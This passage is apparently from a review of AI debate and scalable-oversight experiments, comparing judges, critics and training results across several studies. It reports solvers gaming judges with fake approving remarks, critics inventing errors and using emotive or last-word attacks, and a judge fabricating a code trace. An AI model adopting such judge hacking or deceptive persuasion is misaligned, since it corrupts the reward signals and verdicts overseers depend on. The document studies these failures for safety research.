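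The experiments covered five pairs of agent and judge, all models from before the current generation. The table's last column gives plain accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. It compares how often the critic classified the proposer's answer correctly with how often the judge did after seeing only the answer.

| Agent and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (agent, judge) | Debate's gain in macro-F1, in points | Answers classified correctly (critic, judge) |
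|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 89%, 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 91%, 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 78%, 63% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 80%, 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 76%, 75% |

The gains for the last two pairs could be due to chance. Those experiments were large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about three to five points, but not a smaller one.

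How much better the agent is than the judge at solving problems does not predict where debate helps. The larger Qwen agent outscored its judge by 8.5 points on the programming problems, and gpt-oss-120B outscored its judge by 8.7, yet debate added 14 points for one pair and almost nothing for the other. All five agents were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that does not explain the difference either.

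Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as it was for the first three pairs. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. To measure the second condition, they had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about how the judge reached each verdict. Where debate helped, the judge had done its own checking in 78–100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges mostly summarised the disagreement instead of resolving it. No person has checked the questionnaire ratings, but drops this large are unlikely to come from rating errors alone.

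In one success, the judge checked the critic's objection itself. A programming problem asks for a tree, a branching diagram of n points. Each point's count includes itself and everything below it, and the tree's total is the sum of these counts. The program has to build a tree with a given total s or report that none exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program only checked that s was at least n, and it failed six of ten hidden tests. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. After the critic raised the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried an input that neither the proposer nor the critic had used, n = 3 and s = 3. By the judge's trace, the program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of reporting that none existed, so the judge rejected the answer.

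In a failure with the gpt-oss pair, the proposer's program was correct for every n from 1 upwards but printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic raised this case in its last speech but said the program printed 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1, though the code contains no such rule. It approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

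A judge that could run the program would have caught this at once. The judge's disadvantage in the code experiments therefore came from a missing tool as well as a difference in ability. The missing tool affects critics too, who objected to correct answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates but in at most 1.7% of the logic debates. Elasky and colleagues explain that an invented trace of a program can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it, while a false rule about grids has to fit several worked examples. These experiments don't show whether giving the judge a code interpreter would help debate, by settling disputes, or help consultancy, by making the critic less necessary.

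The two conditions both held for three pairs and both failed for two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. On the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's, so the judge did about as well as it would have by always adopting the critic's verdict. The labels did improve, but nobody had trained these critics to win, and the result doesn't show how the same judges would cope with a critic that was trying to mislead them.

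### The judge's habits and the judge's prompt

Judges also make different kinds of mistakes unaided, so the same protocol can correct a different fault in each. Most of the judges approved too many answers. On the logic puzzles, however, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct grids that it could not have produced itself when it saw only an answer. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval of correct answers by 33.3 points and of wrong answers by 8.5. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's opening left approval of correct answers almost unchanged and cut approval of wrong ones by 35 points.

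In consultancy, the judge hears the proposer explain its answer. Compared with seeing only the answer, hearing the Gemini proposer explain its grid cut the judge's wrongful rejections from 10.8% to 0.8% of all puzzles, but raised wrongful approvals from 13.3% to 18.3%. An explanation makes a rule more convincing whether or not it is correct, so how useful consultancy looks depends on whether the judge starts out suspicious or trusting.

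The prompt can create these habits. The original instructions for judging code told the judge to trace an example itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a program only on the basis of a concrete failing input, and to lean towards approval when in doubt. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and reran the larger Qwen judge, its macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they treat the smaller figure as the more robust estimate. About half of the original lead came from instructions that had made the judge worse at assessing a lone consultant.

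The simpler prompt isn't a neutral standard either. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of the judge's verdicts were in an unreadable form. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also depend on the prompt's wording.

They also replaced the larger Qwen judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the agent, and kept every speech the same. Debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 under the original prompt. The stronger judge could already assess the proposer's answer, so consultancy improved to 0.805 while debate stayed the same. How much a critic helps a judge depends on what that judge can do alone, so a gain measured with one judge is weak evidence of the gain with another.

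### What rebuttals add, and the limits of the diagnostic

A single critique did as well as a whole debate, and on the three successful pairs the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On the pair with the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge was no more accurate afterwards. With the larger Qwen pair, a single critique cost about $21 for the whole set of programming problems, compared with $58 for full debate.

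This null result does not cover training, and it applies only when the critic can state its best objection in its opening. Later turns could still matter for a claim that takes several exchanges to settle, like the count of primes in the original debate proposal.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their two conditions do not translate cleanly to assigned debate, where no agent chooses whether to agree. A researcher could still measure whether the judge checks the debaters' claims, but would need a substitute for the comparison of critic and judge, perhaps how often the debater on the true side finds a flaw that the judge can confirm. Until someone tests a substitute, researchers cannot use the results to predict which pairs of models would benefit from assigned debate.

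The hidden tests, which no agent or judge sees, can also distort a comparison of protocols. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate judges approved wrong answers 90% of the time, against 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks on a first automated pass. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, both ends included. Ten days should give a series of ten, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten, and the judge's approval was counted as an error. Elasky and colleagues argue that such errors hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that correct code will fail a broken test.

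### People who lack expertise or hold mistaken beliefs

All the judges in those experiments were models. People bring their own beliefs to a debate, and two studies took this into account when they recruited judges.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 Americans to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argued using reference sources, and the judges could question it. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 assigned consultancies.

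Much of that ten-point difference comes from people who started with the right answer. When a consultant argued against a correct belief, only 49.3% of judges still held it at the end. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, and debate's lead among them was 15.2 points. Sceptics' accuracy improved under both protocols, so debate's lead among them was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. A comparison using only sceptics would have given little reason to prefer debate.

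The experiments by Carro and colleagues involved 507 people across five conditions. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate comes from 92 of them, and the flat result for consultancy from another 80. The judges were not experts in the technologies under debate, and the debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no source text to quote, so the gap between judges and debaters was one of expertise.

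The difference between the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, is only a little more than one standard error by a rough calculation, and the debate group had started lower. The people who changed their minds provide better evidence. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Confidence rose more in the consultancy group (from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100) than in the debate group (58 to 68), so consultants made people more confident without making them more accurate.

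Debate didn't fully correct mistaken beliefs. People who began with a false general view, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed, went from 20.0% correct to 44.4%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not clearly better than chance, so it is unclear whether judges had learned about the subject or only about the two statements in front of them.

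In both studies, the judges did not know which answer the AI system itself preferred. Judging is harder for someone who does. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that it was right most of the time, and could spend about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

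Knowing which answer the chatbot prefers pulls people towards it. In the earlier experiment with 192 people, a conversation with the chatbot raised participants' odds on its preferred answer about fivefold, or about threefold if they had first read an argument for each side. That weaker pull probably explains why the participants who read the arguments first did better where the chatbot was wrong.

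Researchers examined 72 cases in which a participant was right although the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself, combined what they learned from different questions, or both. In 20, the chatbot argued for the right answer this time. Some of these successes may not last, because newer models may contradict themselves less and a deceptive one would avoid doing so.

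### Models in place of people

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, which might be due to chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no reliable change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

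These judges were weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, but most of them had little to learn on this task. The facts were probably in their training data, and models without an induced belief averaged about 80% correct before any debate, compared with about 48% for human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, people and models differed partly because people lacked much more of the information needed to answer the questions.

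To make the models start out mistaken, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, but the results still did not resemble those of people. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1% correct after debate, while people with a false belief more than doubled their score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did improve, from 3.5% to 20.2%. Part of the problem is that the researchers told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. Models that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, which makes them a poor substitute for people who actually hold the belief.

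Carro and colleagues compare Claude Sonnet 4's failure to benefit from debate with the null results of Elasky and colleagues, and suggest that the same limit applies to assigned debate about facts. The comparison is reasonable but unproven, because Carro and colleagues did not measure how well the debaters could classify the answers. The two failures may therefore have different causes.

Adding more judges also works differently for people and for copies of a model. When the researchers grouped human verdicts in threes and weighted the votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no reliable gain, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. When the copies discussed the question, those in a correct minority gave way more often than those in a mistaken one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels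 of three). In panels that mixed different models and personas, mistaken minorities gave way more often. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so asking a single judge many times, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026, can't correct an error the judge makes consistently.

### Does the substitution err equally for every protocol?

If model judges were less accurate than people by the same amount under every protocol, researchers could still use them to rank protocols. Three studies tested both human and model judges on debate and on assigned consultancy. The table shows how many points debate was ahead of consultancy in final accuracy.

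| Study | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024), stories the judge could not read | 10 | 22 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 10 | 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, the widest gap of the models tested |
| Carro and colleagues, claims about technology | 9 | 2 for Claude Sonnet 4 |

Replacing human judges with models distorted the results differently in the two experiments. In the one on stories, it lowered accuracy by 12 points under debate and 24 under consultancy, which made debate look more than twice as useful as it did with human judges. In the one on technology claims, it made debate look almost useless, so no constant correction would turn the models' results into the human ones. Debate's advantage with human judges was similar in both experiments, but that may be a coincidence, since the agents, questions and participants all differed.

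Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges the same transcripts that people had read and compared the verdicts one by one. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time. Two judges who were each right on 70% of questions and made unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%, so the model and the people tended to make the same mistakes. After consultancies, agreement was 52.2%, close to chance. Giving the model a participant's demographic details and beliefs raised agreement after consultancies to 64.7% but barely changed it after debates.

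A plain model judge was therefore a partial substitute for human judges in debate and a very poor one in consultancy. This is probably because a debate judge sees both sides argued, so the verdict depends less on the judge's own disposition. With only one advocate, the verdict depends heavily on how readily the judge trusts, and people and models differ in that. Critiques and open consultancy also depend on the judge's readiness to trust, but nobody has yet compared human and model judges in those protocols.

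Deference to a system's reputation could add to the error. In an assigned debate, the judge does not know which answer the system prefers. In open consultancy and proposer-critic debate, the judge evaluates the system's own answer, and a person who believes the system is usually right will lean towards it. A model judge whose prompt leaves out the system's track record has less reason to do so, so experiments with model judges may miss a weakness that affects people under only some protocols.

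When a developer plans to use a model to score answers in training, as in RLAIF, experiments with that model as judge test the actual judge, including its prompt and tendencies, rather than a stand-in for a human. Model judges are also the only practical way to run tens of thousands of trials. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model verdicts alongside 507 human ones. For questions about how people judge, model verdicts can suggest which comparisons are worth running, but only human judges can show whether a protocol corrects a person's mistaken belief or leaves them more confident in a wrong answer.

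## Tests without training and tests with training

Most of the judges described so far, human or AI, faced agents that had not been trained to win their approval. Such training pushes an agent towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. Researchers call the strength of this push optimisation pressure. The theory of debate concerns agents that have finished this training, whereas inference-time tests, such as the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, measure agents that have not started it.

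The two measurements can differ a lot. Suppose a judge approves 20% of wrong answers when an agent presents them plainly and 95% when the agent uses a certain authoritative style. If an untrained agent uses that style one time in a hundred, the judge approves about 21% of its wrong answers. A test with a hundred wrong answers would contain about one example of the style. But the style earns more reward, so training makes it more common. Once the agent always uses it, the same judge approves 95% of its wrong answers.

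Protocols also differ in which of the judge's mistakes they reward agents for finding. A lone agent gets more reward only when the judge approves its answer, so it learns which wrong answers the judge will accept. The critic in a proposer-critic debate gets more reward when the judge rejects an answer, so it learns to talk the judge out of right answers as well as wrong ones. In an assigned debate, a trick that works for either side stops giving an advantage once both debaters use it, though it may make the verdicts noisier. A consultant has no opponent to copy the trick or expose it. Two protocols with the same score before training can therefore have very different scores afterward.

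### Early experiments with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Its models are now obsolete, but its baselines still help explain where debate's advantage comes from.

The questions were about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, so the debaters' only advantage was having the text. Before any further training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The researchers then trained it on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies, which made its confidence match its accuracy much better.

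During training, the debater model debated a copy of itself and wrote two versions of each speech. The rest of the debate was played out after each version, and the model learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side at the end. This reward did not depend on the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way, but without an opponent.

Both groups became more persuasive with training. The debaters' estimated win rate against debaters from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultants' success rate with the judge rose from 36% to about half. The judge became about 4 points more accurate with the trained debaters but showed no clear change in accuracy with the trained consultants.

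Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training, as a new judge. The debaters who had done best with the old judge also did best with the new one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the judge used in training.

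Replies between the debaters seemed to have little effect on the judge's accuracy. The researchers compared debate with three ways of presenting the consultants' speeches, and averaged the judge's accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant with an assigned answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
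| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides and comparing them accounted for seven of the nine points between the lone consultant and debate. Single-round debates, which left no room for replies, were as useful to the judge as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debate's remaining lead may come from training, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a rival's better evidence. But their consultants had trained only to persuade the judge with no rival present, so the study can't show what would happen if agents trained for the side-by-side format.

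In an earlier update from NYU's Alignment Research Group, the same researchers built 16 debaters of varying skill and ran one-round debates. The judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, as one would hope from the theory of debate. But the judge was equally accurate when reading two consultants side by side, with almost the same upward trend, so the trend was not evidence for debate in particular.

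The update also showed how much a trend can depend on the judge. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became sharply less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive. The NYU researchers found that accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly, and suspected that this was because they had trained their judge not to side with the consultant. Before that training, two simple additions to the wrong side's speech, neither containing any evidence, raised the judge's error rate by 10 points, but afterwards they had no effect.

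### Training against a weaker judge

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the agents were more capable than the judge, as scalable oversight assumes. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out competition problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

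A single model learned both roles in the debate. As the solver, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it read the solution and argued against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. It could reason privately in both roles. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first response, so they accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver's answers are correct.

They compared debate with training the solver alone against the same judge, and with training it alone on the true answers.

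| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on a lone solver | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critic's reply | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the lone solver and training on true answers. The two-point gain is small, and its size is uncertain. The researchers pooled four debate runs with different settings and three runs of the lone solver, but had only one run with true answers. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the lone solver's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

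The larger difference came after the peak. Judge hacking reduced the lone solver's accuracy, but with debate, accuracy levelled off and the judge's performance held up for much longer. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak. Slower learning may explain some of the stability, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

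Without a critic, the judge declined because the solver learned to add remarks that imitated the judge or a critic and declared the solution sound. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts.

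Training also changed the critic. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, whether the researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. An inference-time test of the instruction to confirm correct solutions would have measured the critic's honesty before the reward removed it. Training could have the same effect on the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which were free to agree with the proposer.

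### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic gave longer and longer speeches and won on almost every problem. It had learned to exploit the judge, which tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, the solver gets almost no reward whether its solutions are right or wrong, so it can no longer learn any mathematics from the reward.

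The prompt set the word limit, and each excess word incurred a penalty. Results were similar at 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic with 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

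This makes it harder to apply the result to other protocols. The method that worked was debate with a particular restriction, which the researchers found by trial and error for one judge with one known weakness. A judge that favours confident language over length would need a different restriction. So would a protocol such as market making, in which the agent earns reward by changing a prediction of what a person will believe.

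Other ways of helping the judge did worse than the plain baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy, and the judge's performance eventually fell further. A test without training might well have favoured either method.

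The value of a rebuttal also depended on training and on the judge. With the standard judge, letting the solver answer the critic did not help, as Elasky and colleagues also found without training. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge held up best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critic, and worst with a lone solver. With the rebuttal, it produced nearly the same solver accuracy as the standard judge with only a critic. In the transcripts, however, the critic often invented errors, and the solver replied with emphatic accusations.

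In a further experiment, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to a similar peak with or without a critic. This was a mild test, because prompted behavior is easier to remove than behavior a model has learned. The researchers also trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to classify solutions quite well, but made slow progress when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A better critic may therefore be of limited use if the judge is too noisy or too resistant to persuasion to learn from it.

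Kenton and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with a fifth of the training problems. The lone solver learned to win the judge's approval faster, and this skill carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. They suggest that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could worsen a model's answers to many others.

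### A similar design with a different outcome

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment similar to theirs that had a less reassuring result. The solver and critic were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, debate raised the solver's accuracy more than training against the judge without debate, and less than training on true answers. But the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

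In the longer of the two debate formats, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after about 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in emotive language regardless of their quality. It would even agree with the solver at first, then attack in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. When the researchers used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the same pattern emerged more slowly.

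The solver could improve while its judge got worse because the training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. The solver could learn as long as right solutions earned more reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose the solver is right 80% of the time, and an intimidated judge approves 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The judge is only about 28% accurate, but a right solution still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Such a judge would be dangerous as a decision aid but could still be useful in training.

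| | Kenton and colleagues | The Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, and largely solved at the start |
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, a less capable model |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself |
| Private reasoning | Not shortened | At most 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Parameters trained | All | Some |
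| Critic's speech | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difference in difficulty, which plausibly matters because it changes how often the critic has a real error to find. If the solver is right on 90% of problems, the critic can win on those only by misleading the judge, whereas a solver that is right on 70% makes a real error on three problems in ten. The cap on reasoning could have a similar effect, since a critic with little room to work through a problem may find it easier to sound certain than to locate a mistake. A weaker judge would probably be misled sooner, as the comparison between the two judges in the Qwen experiment suggests.

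Training only some of the parameters is a less likely cause, because it limits how far a model can move from its original behaviour, which should make an extreme strategy harder to learn.

The critic's word limit is the strongest candidate explanation. The Gemini critic also overpowered its judge when it had no word limit, even though its problems were hard, its reasoning was not restricted and the researchers trained every parameter. So the failure does not require easy problems or short reasoning, though they may make it worse. A word limit may not be enough to prevent the failure when nearly every solution is right.

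Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit on the critic as the only change would test this. If the judge no longer declined, the limit would explain most of the split. If the judge still declined, the researchers could then switch to harder problems and remove the reasoning cap, one at a time. The published Qwen curves come from a single random seed, so each version would need several runs. The researchers estimate that a 100-step run cost about $250.

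### Selecting the best of many attempts

Full training is expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried a cheaper imitation of it. The researchers had a model write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. They then calculated which attempts an agent would choose if it could pick the best of several, without updating the model.

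The method, called best-of-N, works as follows. An agent draws n attempts at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If an attempt ranks r-th from the bottom, the probability that the agent keeps it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The top attempt in a pool of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10, so raising n increases the optimisation pressure. To imitate a debate, the researchers first had the critic choose the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for each solution, then had the solver choose among solutions using those lowered scores. They could adjust the pressure on each player separately, which is difficult in real training because both players learn at once.

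The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge on 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. When the solver alone chose the best of up to 20 attempts, it improved by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the judge approved more of its solutions but fewer were right. Adding a critic that simply followed its prompt removed this effect on programming and also improved results on the proofs.

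Optimising the critic as well as the solver made almost no measurable difference. Arcadia Alignment concluded that most of debate's benefit in these settings came from optimising the solver against a fixed critic. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where the solver gained more from extra reasoning. The general pattern was the same with a few other agents and judges.

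The results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found that a solver did no better with a critic that did not learn than it did alone. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The disagreement could arise because best-of-N only chooses among answers the model already writes. If a trick that a fixed critic always misses appears once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it, whereas a solver trained across questions may find it and then use it on every question. One way to test this explanation is to train one solver against a frozen copy of its starting model and another against a critic that keeps learning, then compare them.

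The absence of an effect is also weak evidence, because each problem cost about $500 and the researchers could afford only a few. Choosing among fewer and fewer critiques also makes the estimates noisier, which could hide a modest benefit. On five of the ten main programming problems, a more strongly selected critic did help, because it found an input that made the program fail. On at least one problem, none of the available critiques contained such an input, and stronger selection made matters worse. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic must be able to find errors that the judge can check.

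Best-of-N is therefore a useful filter. A protocol that fails when agents choose from a few attempts is unlikely to work in training, but one that passes may still fail there. Arcadia Alignment regard passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

### A protocol with a stronger guarantee

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on prover-estimator debate, in which one agent (the prover) splits a claim into smaller ones and the other (the estimator) estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is easy to check. This is meant to stop a dishonest agent from hiding an error in a part of the argument that nobody can check in practice.

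Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game. They used reading questions and small open models, mostly Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, but also versions with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger model checked the final claims. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and trained the prover on the reward from whole debates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and it often gave probabilities near one half even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Its reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the measured difference between its behaviour and the original model's barely changed.

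Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and learning. They argue that ordinary training may be unable to find an honest strategy even when it is the best one available. The distinction is important, but their experiment tests it only weakly. The prover hardly changed, so it was never under much optimisation pressure, and the result shows that training failed to start, not that it led to a bad outcome. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure whether the prover hid errors, which is the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They do not regard their results as refuting the theory.

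Neither kind of evidence carries over easily, as the comparison with Kenton and colleagues shows. They trained capable models successfully with a simple critic, but their game does not break an answer into parts, so the guarantee for prover-estimator debate does not cover it. Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate itself, but their models did not learn to play it.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

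A developer would like to know in advance how long a judge will stay reliable during training. That may depend mainly on the gap in ability between the judge and the agent, so that a judge far ahead of the agent stays reliable longer. Or it may depend mainly on the judge's own ability to recognise wrong answers. The experiment with a weakened judge can't separate these explanations, because weakening the judge also changes the gap.

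In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The study used no critic, so it concerns ordinary training against a judge model's verdicts. Wang chose some pairings in which the gap was larger but the judge was weaker, so that the two explanations led to different predictions.

To measure the damage, Wang tracked the share of wrong answers that the judge approved. If this share is FPR₀ at the start and FPR later, the fooled fraction is

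h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

A judge that goes from approving 27% of wrong answers to approving 86% has an h of about 0.8. One planned comparison paired a model with 0.5 billion parameters with a judge with 3 billion, and a model with 1.5 billion with a judge with 7 billion. The judge was larger relative to the model in the first pair, so h should have taken at least as long to rise there. But h reached one half after about 26 steps in the first pair, compared with about 90 in the second. A second planned comparison found a difference in the same direction.

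The final level of h depended on how well the judge could separate right from wrong answers before training. Wang measured this by the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, this probability had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the final h, so better judges tended to approve fewer wrong answers in the end. Within each family of models, the larger judge also tended to do better.

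This is some evidence that a test without training can predict part of what training will do, but the prediction is imprecise. Two judges that scored almost the same before training, 0.702 and 0.697, ended with h at 0.98 and 0.80. Judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different developers ended between 0.37 and 0.85. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally establish that the judge's ability mattered more than the gap. Almost all the judges were also at least as capable as the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges that are less capable.

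This training did not raise average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points in any pairing, although the judges approved more and more answers. Training on true answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but gave the smaller model no clear gain. In one case, the strongest Qwen judge accepted an answer that was correct in every step except the final sum, where the answering model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

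A similar forecast for debate would also need to measure how easily a critic can make a judge reject right answers. Wang's test measures how easily a judge accepts wrong answers, which is the weakness a lone solver exploits. The critics that overpowered their judges in the Gemini and Qwen experiments did so by making them reject right answers, and a judge could score well on Wang's test and still be vulnerable to this.

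## Whether trends with stronger models hold across protocols

Scalable oversight matters most for AI systems stronger than any that exist. Nobody can yet run a debate between such systems, and many of the questions that only they could answer would have no answer key for scoring the judge. So researchers run a protocol with a series of models, from weak to strong, and use the trend in the results to estimate how well the protocol would work with stronger models.

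A developer might reasonably prefer a protocol whose judges are 70% accurate but improve with stronger models over one whose judges are 85% accurate but get worse. But a trend found with one protocol may not appear with another. The trend also depends on whether "stronger" means using better agents, training one agent to be more persuasive, or improving the judge.

### Stronger debaters before the same judge

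In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more correct answers about stories that only the debaters could read. Their models are obsolete, but later studies, including one by Arnesen and colleagues, have looked for the same relationship.

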